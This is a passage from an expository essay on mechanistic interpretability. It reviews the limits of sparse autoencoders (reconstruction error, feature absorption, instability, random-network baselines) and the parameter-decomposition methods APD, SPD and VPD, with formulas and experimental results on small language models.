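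Shi and colleagues give later figures for this kind of tracing. Anthropic researchers replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with 10 million sparse latents, adding error terms for whatever the latents missed. Weighted by strength, 61 percent of the paths they traced from input to output avoided the error terms. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers judged that the method gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

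One remedy is to fine-tune the model while leaving the SAE unchanged. IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, describes how researchers trained models of up to 27 billion parameters to keep their outputs close to the originals when the SAE was inserted. This took only 15 million tokens and changed at most 3 percent of the parameters, and inserting the SAE then reduced performance far less. However, the SAE now describes a slightly different model from the one people wanted to understand.

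### Errors that larger dictionaries leave behind

Researchers call the part of an activation vector that an SAE fails to rebuild its *dark matter*. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied it in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, using public SAEs of many sizes. Larger SAEs made smaller errors, but mostly struggled with the same tokens as the smaller ones. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the unexplained share of the variance roughly followed

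$$0.186+2.708\,N^{-0.317}$$

where $N$ is the number of latents. The formula gives 31 percent for 16,000 latents and 22 percent for a million, and it never falls below 18.6 percent. That floor is an extrapolation beyond the sizes anyone had trained, so it doesn't prove that part of the activation is out of reach.

Engels and colleagues could predict part of the error with a linear function of the original activation vector, with an average $R^2$ between 0.15 and 0.72 depending on the SAE. This suggests that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces. The predictable part shrinks as the dictionary grows, so it probably includes features that a larger SAE would find.

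The rest of the error, called nonlinear error, stayed about the same size in the middle layers however many latents the SAE had, as long as the number active per token was fixed. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59 percent of its variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for one trained on the predictable part, and its latents were harder to interpret. Both parts of the error raised the model's loss in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part isn't harmless noise.

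Engels and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the nonlinear error. Replacing the one-step encoder with a slower search for the best latent values reduced it only very slightly. Predicting the error from the outputs of SAEs at earlier points in the model reduced it more.

Unexplained variance is also a poor measure of what an SAE has missed. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which the direction with the most variance at one place in a model had no effect on the output after the first token. An ordinary SAE used 593 latents for that direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output rather than the activation vector used two.

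### Latents with holes in them

Adding latents to a dictionary also changes what the existing latents mean. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE for Gemma-2-2B that has one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". This is called *feature splitting*, and it does little harm here because both latents are easy to recognise.

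But training can also reward SAEs for splitting features that have no finer structure. Shi and colleagues describe a test on artificial data with only two features, each producing a round cloud of points in 100 dimensions. A randomly built dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two latents. A researcher who found the 1,000 latents might reasonably mistake them for 1,000 distinctions that the network makes.

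*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. It occurs when one feature always comes with another. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. Suppose 25 percent of tokens start with S, 5 percent are the word "short", and the two features have directions at right angles. The SAE can give each feature its own latent, or it can point the "short" latent along the sum of the two directions and leave the "starts with S" latent off for that word.

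| Token | Latent values with separate latents | Latent values with absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Another word starting with S (20%) | "Starts with S" 1 | "Starts with S" 1 |
| "short" (5%) | "Starts with S" 1, "short" 1 | "Short" 1.41 |
| Average sum of latent values | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Both dictionaries rebuild every vector perfectly, but the one with absorption has a lower sparsity penalty, so training favours it. The result is a latent for "starts with S, except *short*".

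Absorption doesn't require superposition. Chanin and colleagues showed this with four features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature could occur only together with another, the SAE absorbed the more general one.

They then found the same thing in Gemma-2-2B. One latent looked like a good detector for words starting with S, but it did not fire on "short", which the model could spell. A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction contained only a small component of the "starts with S" direction, but it fired about five times as strongly as the main latent normally would, which made up the difference. Switching this latent off badly damaged the model's ability to name the first letter, but had little effect if they first removed the "starts with S" component from it.

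Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the size or sparsity did not eliminate it. They measured it only on first-letter spelling, using thresholds they set by hand. Still, absorption is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a latent as a detector. A latent for deception could work on every example a researcher checks but fail to activate on one kind of deception that has its own latent.

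The best repair so far is the Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several dictionaries at once, each contained in the next. If the sizes are $m_1<m_2<\dots<m_n$, the main part of the loss is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\lVert x-\hat x_{m_i}\big\rVert^2$$

where $\hat x_{m_i}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m_i$ latents alone. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she" and "Lily". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which now had its own. Nesting removes much of the incentive for this. The smallest dictionary has no "Lily" latent, so its latent for female words has to cover that name too.

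Bussmann and colleagues report much less absorption with Matryoshka sparse autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, but slightly higher reconstruction error. Shi and colleagues summarise a larger comparison in which increasing the number of latents from 4,000 to 65,000 worsened absorption in every design except Matryoshka. But the nesting imposes a hierarchy of general and specific features, whether or not the model uses one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels.

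### No single dictionary

Leask and colleagues tested in 2025 whether latents are a network's basic units by moving latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If they were, the larger dictionary would contain everything in the smaller one, plus some units that the smaller one had missed. Some latents were new, and adding all those that resembled nothing in the smaller dictionary cut its squared error by about 10 percent. But Bussmann and colleagues report that only about a third of the latents were new when the dictionary doubled in size. The rest were sparser representations of concepts already in the smaller dictionary.

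Leask and colleagues also asked whether latents could be broken down further. They took the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary and trained a second SAE on them, as though they were activation vectors. The second SAE had 2,304 entries, with about four active at a time, and accounted for 55 percent of the variance. The researchers concluded that many latents combine simpler concepts. The sparsity penalty encourages such combinations because it is lower for a single "red triangle" latent than for separate "red" and "triangle" latents. Shi and colleagues point out that the test examined only the directions, not how the model uses them, so it doesn't show which level of description the model uses.

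Paulo and Belrose also reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn different features, and Nelson and colleagues found the same on Pythia-160M. Leask and colleagues found much closer agreement between small dictionaries of 3,072 latents, where 94 percent of the latents in one had a close match in the other. But they counted latents with similar directions as matches, whereas Nelson and colleagues counted latents that are active on the same input, so the results aren't directly comparable.

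Which latents fail to reappear matters more. Shi and colleagues describe 2026 work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who estimated how likely each latent was to return in a new training run. The stable latents carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next token. The unstable ones were mostly rare, responded to superficial properties of the text and had weak effects. Together, though, they occupied subspaces that did reappear, so different runs had apparently produced different axes for the same small space.

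### Random networks and random directions

An interpretability score is evidence about a trained network only if it would be lower for an untrained one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the models' weights with random numbers and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. They then had another language model describe the latents and test the descriptions, much as Bricken and colleagues had used Claude to do.

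The scores for random and trained models were similar in many settings, especially for the larger models. In a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance. Random networks therefore seem to preserve enough of the structure of text for an SAE to find latents that score well.

In the trained models, however, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect of more abstract features, whereas most latents in the random models responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. Bricken and colleagues had seen the same pattern in their shuffled one-layer model. Heap and colleagues conclude that the usual scores don't measure how abstract a latent is, and they recommend routinely using random networks as a comparison.

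*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability researchers should treat any explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against a network that cannot contain the claimed mechanism. This could be a fully random network. A partly trained network, or one with a single block of layers randomised, can also help locate where a result comes from. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions because it made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance.

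Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version, each latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. On Gemma-2-2B, this restricted SAE scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a normal one. It also did as well as the normal SAE (0.73 compared with 0.72) at *causal editing*, which here means changing one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

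Under this restriction, the latents can still learn a good deal about the model's features while staying "close" to where they started. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, so a direction that starts at right angles to a feature can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

The versions with completely fixed directions are a cleaner test, and they did worse, explaining 58 percent of the variance, compared with 85 percent for a normal SAE, and scoring about 0.6 for causal editing. Yet at one setting they matched normal SAEs, at 0.70, on a test of whether a single latent can detect a given concept. Korznikov and colleagues suggest this is because, with tens of thousands of latents, some will line up with any concept by chance. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers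 evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on the method.

They also built artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, three of four SAE designs found only 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost all common ones, while explaining about 71 percent of the variance. The fourth, TopK, found 43 percent. This test is very hard because, by the earlier estimate of $k\log(n/k)$ for a decoder that searches, 20 of 3,200 features need on the order of 100 dimensions, which is about all the data has. But when all the features were equally common, TopK found 99.9 percent of them and another design found only three of the 3,200. The data therefore contained enough information to find the features, and most of the SAEs failed to use it.

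### Detecting known concepts and finding new ones

If SAE latents are good features, they should be useful for detecting concepts. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers reported that SAEs did worse than simple probes, and other teams found much the same. Shi and colleagues summarise two of these studies. Kantamneni and colleagues tested conditions where SAEs might be expected to help, such as few labelled examples, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. Ordinary logistic regression on the activation vectors did better than SAEs on average in every condition. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts on Gemma models, and five methods trained on labelled examples beat SAE latents at detection.

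SAEs also did badly at steering in the study by Wu and colleagues. On a scale from 0 to 2, they scored 0.165, while asking for the behaviour in the prompt scored 0.894. Some of that gap came from choosing the wrong latents. When Jørgensen and Hansen used labelled examples to choose latents in 2026, SAE steering came close to the benchmark's fine-tuning method but still scored below prompting.

Board games allow a stricter test, because the rules define exactly what a network should represent. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a transformer that had learned chess from lists of moves, and checked whether single latents matched properties of the board. Their best dictionaries scored 0.48, while linear probes scored 0.98, which shows that the dictionaries missed much of what the network represents. SAEs trained on a random transformer scored only 0.11, so this test, unlike the interpretability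 scores, separates a trained network from a random one.

Defenders reply that SAEs should be used to discover concepts, not to detect known ones. A probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already have thought of the concept, whereas an SAE can suggest concepts that nobody was looking for. For example, a sparse dictionary led researchers to the curve that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count characters. Absorption also matters less for discovery. A latent that misses "short" can still point a researcher to the concept of first letters, and the researcher can then train a probe that covers every case.

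This reply makes sense, but it lowers the standard an SAE has to meet. Shi and colleagues note that the comparisons with probes don't measure the value of discovering unforeseen concepts. A useful test would be to hide an unusual behaviour in a model and compare how quickly people find it with an SAE and with other tools. A list of striking latents isn't enough, because nobody knows how many equally important concepts the dictionary left out.

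### What a failed dictionary shows

An SAE may fail because it is a poor tool for finding features that do exist. It may also fail because activation vectors are not sparse sums of fixed directions, in which case the theory of features behind the method is wrong. The most pessimistic explanation is that the network has no parts that people could interpret, as premise 3 implies.

Several of the failures clearly come from the dictionary method. Absorption and needless splitting both occur in artificial data whose features the researchers chose. A TopK SAE found nearly every feature in data where another SAE found almost none. In the chess model, probes could detect properties that the dictionaries missed. Matryoshka training reduces absorption without changing the network, and Bussmann and colleagues take this as a sign that other problems with SAEs may also be easier to solve than people thought.

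If the theory of features is wrong, a larger dictionary or a better encoder would not remove all of the error, and another kind of unit should fit better. The nonlinear error is consistent with the first prediction, and the unstable latents are consistent with the second, because the stable subspace they share is a better unit than any single direction. Shi and colleagues also report that SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B need far more latents to cover a curved feature than the curve has dimensions.

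*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) proposes that SAEs miss how features combine. For example, "surprise" means something different with "birthday" than with "diagnosis". Adding a component that models such combinations to an SAE for OpenLLaMA-3B reduced reconstruction error by 41 percent. However, in an earlier version trained in two steps, linear terms made up 95.5 percent of the correction, and Claflin grants that a much larger SAE might learn some of what those terms capture. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the original SAE was too limited more strongly than the claim that features combine in a way no dictionary could represent.

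The claim that a network has no readable parts is much harder to test, because any failure to find them is compatible with it. The claim would become more plausible if very different methods, including ones that start from labelled concepts, all failed on the same part of a network. For concepts people can name, the evidence is against it, since simple probes usually succeed where SAEs do poorly. But probes can't test for properties that nobody has a concept of.

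Disagreement between sparse dictionaries is not evidence that a network is intrinsically opaque. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes cases in which even the best explanation fits badly from cases in which several incompatible explanations fit equally well. In the second case the network has too many explanations, and the remedy is to restrict what counts as an explanation or to run more targeted experiments.

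The nonlinear error is the strongest candidate for something unreadable, because it affects the model's output, persists in larger dictionaries and yields less interpretable latents. But Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the SAE itself may introduce some of it. They also reduced it using information from earlier layers, which shows that at least part of it has structure that a single-layer dictionary misses. Finding out whether the rest is unreadable will require a method that doesn't depend on rebuilding activation vectors.

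## Decomposing the weights instead of the activations

Some researchers try to work around superposition through parameter decomposition, which means splitting a network's weights, rather than its activation vectors, into parts that each perform one function. This can work if people can understand the parts even where feature directions overlap.

### What activations leave out

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (Chughtai and Bushnaq, 2025) argues that people who study one layer's activations in isolation are likely to find features of the activations, which describe statistical patterns in the vectors, rather than features of the model, which are the ones its later calculations use.

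In one of their examples, a model takes in a pair of numbers that always lies on a complicated curve in the training data, but it treats the two numbers as independent. A researcher who plots the activations will see the curve and may think it matters, although none of the model's calculations depend on it.

Another example is an MLP layer that computes $x^2$ from a single number $x$ with ten ReLU neurons. Each neuron's output is a bent line, and the next weight matrix adds the ten lines in proportions that approximate $x^2$. The activation vector has ten dimensions, but the matrix's output depends on only one direction in that space. Training an SAE on the activations does not favor that direction, because only the next matrix distinguishes it from the others.

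In this case a researcher could just look at the next matrix. Chughtai and Bushnaq then imagine 40,000 neurons that compute 80,000 such functions, with ten neurons for each function. The functions' subspaces have to overlap, and the useful directions are no longer obvious. Many SAE latents would still roughly fit some task, so the dictionary could look interpretable even though it contained the wrong directions.

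The criticism does not cover every method that uses activations. Transcoders, for example, also use information about what a layer computes, though Chughtai and Bushnaq doubt that basic versions would solve the problems in all their examples. In the discussion of *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, one of them agrees that the criticism is not conclusive.

A reader of the same post objects that safety can't be judged from the weights alone. The same weights might be harmless in a classifier for one problem and dangerous in one for another, so people still need to know what the inputs mean. Researchers who decompose weights also use texts to label the parts they find.

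### Four requirements for a component

All the weights of a network form one long list of numbers, or a point in *parameter space*. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed writing this list as a sum of other lists of the same length, called parameter components. Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue. The weights responsible may be scattered over many neurons and layers, but together they form a single direction in parameter space, which would be one component. Removing that component should change the output only when the network uses the fact.

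There are endless ways to write a list of numbers as a sum, so the components have to meet further conditions. Braun and colleagues gave three. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use four:

- **Parameter-faithful.** The components add up to the network's weights.
- **Minimal.** The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- **Mechanistically faithful.** Any set of components that includes the needed ones gives the same output.
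- **Simple.** Each component involves as little computation as possible. Otherwise the whole network could count as one component.

The third condition rules out decompositions that are only lookup tables. Without it, someone could build a component for each training text that reproduces the network's output on that text alone, and declare it the only one needed there. One more component, which no text needs, could make the components add up to the network's weights. This decomposition would reveal nothing about how the network works. It fails the third condition because switching some of the other texts' components back on would ruin the output.

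### More pieces than the rank

The more recent methods build components from rank-one matrices, which have the form $uv^\top$. Such a matrix measures how much of the direction $v$ is in its input and outputs a vector along $u$ scaled by that amount. The *rank* of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it, but a decomposition can always use more.

Take the earlier code with three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Its decoder computes $\text{ReLU}(Dh)$, where

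$$D=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-0.5&0.87\\-0.5&-0.87\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix has rank two. We can split it by columns into two pieces, each reading one coordinate of $h$, or by rows into three, each reading one feature's direction. If only the second feature is active, with value 1, then $h=(-0.5,\,0.87)$, and the pieces contribute the following.

| Split | Contribution of each piece | Pieces needed |
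|---|---|---|
| Two pieces, by coordinate | (−0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and (0, 0.75, −0.75) | 2 |
| Three pieces, by feature | (−0.5, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −0.5) | 1 |

Both splits add up to (−0.5, 1, −0.5), which the ReLU turns into the correct answer, (0, 1, 0). We can remove or shrink the three-way split's pieces for the first and third features in any combination without changing that answer, whereas removing either piece of the two-way split gives a wrong answer. When only one feature is active, the three-way split always needs one piece, while the two-way split needs both pieces for two of the three features. The three-way split is therefore better by the minimality criterion, even though the matrix has rank two.

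The three pieces read from overlapping directions, so each picks up interference from the other features. The pieces still count as unneeded in this example because the ReLU removes that interference. So whether a piece is needed has to depend on the network's output, after the nonlinear steps.

Rank-one pieces are less informative when the real mechanism has a higher rank. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, illustrate this with an existing toy model that stores five features in two dimensions and has an identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, between the encoder and the decoder. Decomposition splits the encoder and the decoder into one piece per feature, but it splits the identity matrix into two pieces that are always active. Many other pairs would add up to the same matrix, so neither piece is meaningful on its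 own.

### From attributions to random ablations

Braun and colleagues called their method attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It then adds up the $k$ components with the largest estimates and trains that sum to reproduce the network's output. Other terms in the training loss make all the components add up to the original weights and favour low-rank components that span few layers.

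APD recovered the known mechanisms, with small errors, in three toy models: the ReLU autoencoder from *Toy Models of Superposition*, the compressed-computation model, and a deeper version of that model. But every component is as large as the network, so a thousand components take a thousand times the memory. The researcher also has to choose $k$ in advance, and gradients often poorly predict the effect of removing a component.

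Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed all three problems with a method known as SPD. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one *subcomponents*, which take far less memory. A helper network predicts each subcomponent's *causal importance* $g_c$ on the current input, from 0 (not needed) to 1 (fully needed). Training then replaces the matrix with

$$W'=\sum_c m_c\,u_c v_c^\top,\qquad m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c$$

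where each $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A needed subcomponent keeps its full strength, while an unneeded one gets a random strength. Training penalises both changes in the network's output and high importance values, so the helper network learns to mark a subcomponent as needed only if the output depends on it.

SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all of APD's toy models and in two harder ones, including the model with the identity matrix. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Riggs, 2025) then extended the method to small transformers.

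### Ablations chosen to do damage

Random ablations seldom include the worst case. Bushnaq and colleagues found that if a decomposition was not also trained against that case, an optimiser could set the strengths of the supposedly unneeded subcomponents so that the output was worse than random guessing. Their 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore also trains against ablations chosen by gradient ascent to damage the output as much as possible.

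VPD also adds a penalty that favours splitting a rank-one subcomponent if it does unrelated jobs on different tokens. For a subcomponent needed on $f$ tokens in a batch, the penalty is roughly $f\log_2(1+f)$. One subcomponent needed on 1,000 tokens adds about 9,970 to the penalty, whereas two needed on 500 tokens each add about 8,970 in total.

An adversary that can choose ablations freely for each text would be too strict a test for a network that computes in superposition. Suppose that, of 400 unused circuits, half add 0.01 of interference to an output and half subtract 0.01. These cancel, but an adversary that removes only the negative half leaves an error of 2. Bushnaq and colleagues do not want to count all 400 circuits as needed because of such errors, so when they evaluate a decomposition, they make the adversary use the same ablations on every text in a batch. It then has to find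 systematic faults.

### A small language model in ten thousand pieces

VPD decomposed 24 weight matrices in a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on a large collection of text called the Pile. These were all the weight matrices except those that convert tokens to vectors and back. The model's residual stream is 768 numbers wide, and each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons. The decomposition allowed up to 38,912 subcomponents, but only 9,972 remained live, meaning that their average causal importance stayed above one in a million. Processing a token required 205 of the live subcomponents on average, or 2.1 percent.

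| Version of the model | Loss | Training compute for an equally good model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded subcomponents at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Needed subcomponents only | 2.94 | 12% |

The subcomponents together reproduce the original model well, but the ones marked as needed fall well short of it on their own. Their 12 percent is close to the 10 percent for GPT-4 with a single SAE inserted, even though VPD decomposes every layer. The percentages are hard to compare, however, because the two models differ so much in size and training.

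The decomposition also fails under adversarial optimisation. After 20 steps, the KL divergence between the new output and the original was 0.83, where zero means identical predictions. After 160 steps it was 25. Some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents therefore still strongly affect the output.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once. For a given number of active parts, VPD raised the loss less, under three ways of counting those parts. But VPD trains on the model's final output, while standard transcoders train on each layer's activations, which gives VPD an advantage in this test. When they trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD no longer did better in every comparison, though it was more robust to kinds of ablation not used in training.

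To measure interpretability, the researchers showed a language model several texts on which a subcomponent was needed and one on which it was not, and asked the model to find the odd one out. Subcomponents did about as well as latents from standard transcoders and better than latents from transcoders trained on the final output. This held only after the researchers ignored causal importances below 0.1, which they justify by the small effect on the decomposed model's performance.

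VPD did best on the test for feature splitting. When the researchers varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, the number of live ones stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, under a slightly different definition of "live". The number of live transcoder latents grew almost in proportion to the dictionary size. VPD trains with unneeded subcomponents partly switched on, so specialised duplicates of a general subcomponent would interfere with one another.

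### Attention spread across heads

An attention layer has several *heads*. Each head compares a *query* from the current token with *keys* from earlier tokens to determine how much information to copy from each of them. Researchers usually study heads one at a time, but the query and key subcomponents in this model generally span several heads.

In the model's second layer, one head gives about 60 percent of its attention to the previous token. Researchers would normally call it the "previous token head". VPD instead attributes this behaviour to one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both needed on more than 96 percent of tokens. Switching off the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them.

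Another query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It interacts, mostly in two heads, with one key subcomponent for "it" and another that responds mainly to "there". Together they detect phrases such as "it is" and "there seems". They sometimes make mistakes, such as linking a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

### Six subcomponents or 150

After "The princess lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that could make this prediction with all the others switched off. They found six, which form two readable paths. One carries information about gender from "princess", and the other uses the verb "lost" to predict a pronoun. With only these six, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895.

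The probability of "her" fell below 0.0005 when an adversary could partly restore the other subcomponents. The six subcomponents can produce "her", but they leave out the parts of the model that suppress other continuations. A search that took adversarial ablations into account kept 150 subcomponents. An adversary still lowered the probability to 0.443, so some of the relevant computation was missing.

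This is a problem for many studies that explain a behaviour with a small circuit. The six subcomponents are easy to understand and are enough to produce the right answer, but they do not explain well how the model reaches it. The larger set is more faithful, but the researchers did not try to understand all of it. They also traced only how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a given prompt, while a full explanation would describe the function that connects them.

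### Editing the weights by hand

If a subcomponent $uv^\top$ does one job, changing $u$ should change what the model does in that situation and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on text emoticons, such as ":)". They found a subcomponent that is active on the first character of an emoticon but has little or no activity on the same character elsewhere. They changed its matrix to

$$W'=W+(u_{\text{new}}-u)\,v^\top$$

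choosing $u_{\text{new}}$ so that the subcomponent would strongly promote the letter "o". The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, such as ":o".

Bushnaq and colleagues compared the manual edit with LoRA, a common method that adds a small trained matrix to existing weights. With 947 training examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the manual edit, near emoticons and in other text. With ten examples, it had fewer side effects near emoticons but more elsewhere. They call the example cherry-picked because the model happened to have several subcomponents devoted to emoticons. The example shows that a researcher can use a decomposition to make a predictable change, but it does not yet show that this is the best way to make one.

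Vigouroux and Sharkey made a similar edit in a 12-layer transformer with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings. Python programmers usually write "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". The researchers took two pairs of subcomponents specific to these phrases and swapped the directions they write to. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while most other predictions hardly changed. Training had never tested such a swap, so its success is good evidence that these subcomponents do what their labels suggest.

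### Cost and choice of data

VPD takes a lot of compute even for a small model. The helper network that predicts causal importance has about 540 million parameters, judging by its stated dimensions, which is eight times as many as the model under study. Researchers have to train this network, but they don't have to understand it, because they can check its predictions by ablation.

Vigouroux and Sharkey save compute by decomposing only the mechanisms that matter for chosen texts, leaving everything else in one large component per matrix. For CSS, a language for styling web pages, this took about 7 percent of the computation of the full decomposition. A model built from the resulting 1,638 subcomponents alone behaved much like the original on CSS, but its predictions became far worse on every other language tested.

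The result depends on the texts the researcher chooses. The numpy and pandas phrases use 1,708 subcomponents in the full decomposition of the four-layer model, but the targeted decomposition of the same phrases has only 77. If several subcomponents always act together on the chosen texts, the method can merge them. If the researcher doesn't include general text alongside the chosen texts, the components' effects on other text are arbitrary.

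Both the targeted and the full method can also miss backup mechanisms. If either of two mechanisms can produce an answer alone, the penalty on importance favours keeping only one. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a toy model with two redundant ways of copying a number, and the decomposition missed many of the subcomponents involved. Someone who tried to remove dangerous knowledge by deleting the mechanism a decomposition found might leave another copy in place.

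Repeated runs do not fully agree either. When the full decomposition starts from different random seeds, the directions of the best-matching subcomponents have an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5. Some of this disagreement is harmless, because a mechanism of rank above one can be split into rank-one pieces in many ways. Grouping the pieces into full components should help, but the current method groups subcomponents only by whether they are needed on the same token, so it can miss a mechanism that uses one subcomponent on an earlier token and another on a later one.

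### Larger models and a rival method

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tested VPD on one weight matrix from each of three larger models and compared it with their own method, ASPD. They used a similar odd-one-out test, in which random guessing scores 0.20.

| Model | VPD | ASPD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.22 | 0.57 |

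VPD scored close to chance on the two larger models, even when the researchers ignored low causal importances. They also removed subcomponents to change chosen SAE features. With VPD, the effects were no better targeted than those of removing subcomponents at random. With ASPD on Qwen-3-8B, the effects were 6.7 times better targeted than those of random removal for a single feature.

The team that developed a competing method produced these results, decomposing one matrix at a time. VPD takes careful tuning, so a team with more VPD experience might do better. Still, this is the most direct evidence about larger models, and nothing in it suggests that VPD's success on a small transformer carries over to them.

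ASPD succeeds partly by dropping some of VPD's aims. It pairs each weight component with one sparse feature of the activations and trains the components to reproduce the matrix's immediate output. It does not require the components to add up to the original weights or to withstand every combination of ablations. Cao and colleagues tried adding these requirements and found mixed or negative effects. Because ASPD pairs components with sparse features, it also depends on the assumption that activation vectors are sums of such features, an assumption parameter decomposition was supposed to avoid.

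### Fewer MLP subcomponents than neurons

The number of live subcomponents is evidence about whether MLP layers compute more functions than they have neurons. A layer with 3,072 neurons can be split neuron by neuron into 6,144 rank-one pieces, because each neuron has one set of incoming and one set of outgoing weights. If the layer computed many more functions than that, we would expect VPD to find more pieces.

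| Layer | Live subcomponents, attention and MLP | Needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3,709 | 45 |
| Second | 848 | 19 |
| Third | 1,943 | 50 |
| Fourth | 3,472 | 92 |

Every layer has far fewer than 6,144 live subcomponents, even with attention included. In the second layer, 386 of them are in attention, which leaves 462 for an MLP with 3,072 neurons. VPD left most of the available subcomponents unused, and adding more made little difference, so the number available does not explain the low counts.

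This is evidence against the idea that neurons mix unrelated concepts because the MLP has too few neurons. At least in the second layer, the model seems to use several neurons for each job. Linsefors, one of VPD's developers, relies on results like this to argue against superposition among MLP neurons. But the count does not show that individual neurons have clear meanings, because each neuron can contribute to many subcomponents.

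The count may also be too low. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a theoretical network that runs 64 circuits through layers of 21 neurons. Circuits that share neurons can add up to a single rank-one matrix, so a decomposition without the frequency penalty would find only eight pieces. The penalty is meant to separate these circuits, but it does not always succeed. For example, one subcomponent on the "princess" path responds to both female names and scientific text. The decomposition may also miss rare mechanisms, since the model predicts much worse when only the needed subcomponents are active.

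The residual stream, by contrast, has only 768 dimensions, and all 9,972 live subcomponents read from it or write to it. That is about 13 subcomponents per dimension, so their directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. Many of the directions may coincide, since a subcomponent that writes a feature should share a direction with those that read it, but there are enough subcomponents that different directions could still overlap considerably.

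### Whether there are mechanisms to find

Parameter decomposition assumes that a network has separate mechanisms and uses only some of them at a time. Braun and colleagues include the qualification "if such mechanisms exist", and Bushnaq and colleagues accept that a network without modular parts could not be decomposed in this way. Researchers know the mechanisms in a toy model because they designed the task, but in a language model they can only check how well a proposed set of mechanisms meets the four requirements.

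In the four-layer model, about 2 percent of the live subcomponents are enough for recognisable predictions on a given token, which would be surprising if every part of the network mattered all the time. But those predictions are noticeably worse than the original model's, and strong adversarial ablations show that the remaining subcomponents are not irrelevant. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much greater robustness is possible. They also propose replacing the division into needed and unneeded parts with a sliding scale, so that researchers could include more subcomponents for a more accurate explanation.

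A sliding scale would change what premise 3 has to claim. People can describe the roles of many subcomponents in the small model, even though its residual stream has overlap, so overlap does not make readable parts impossible to find there. A defender of the premise could still argue that a faithful explanation always needs too many parts for a person to follow. The 150 subcomponents behind one pronoun make that a serious worry, but the opacity would then come from the number of parts, which does not depend on overlap.

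## Whether overlap can be designed out

Dictionaries and parameter decomposition both start from a finished network. Premise 4 also rules out designing a network so that its features don't overlap in the first place. Making a network readable is easy if its performance doesn't matter. As Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Softmax Linear Units*, one could replace a language model with a linear regression, which is easy to read but would probably perform very badly.

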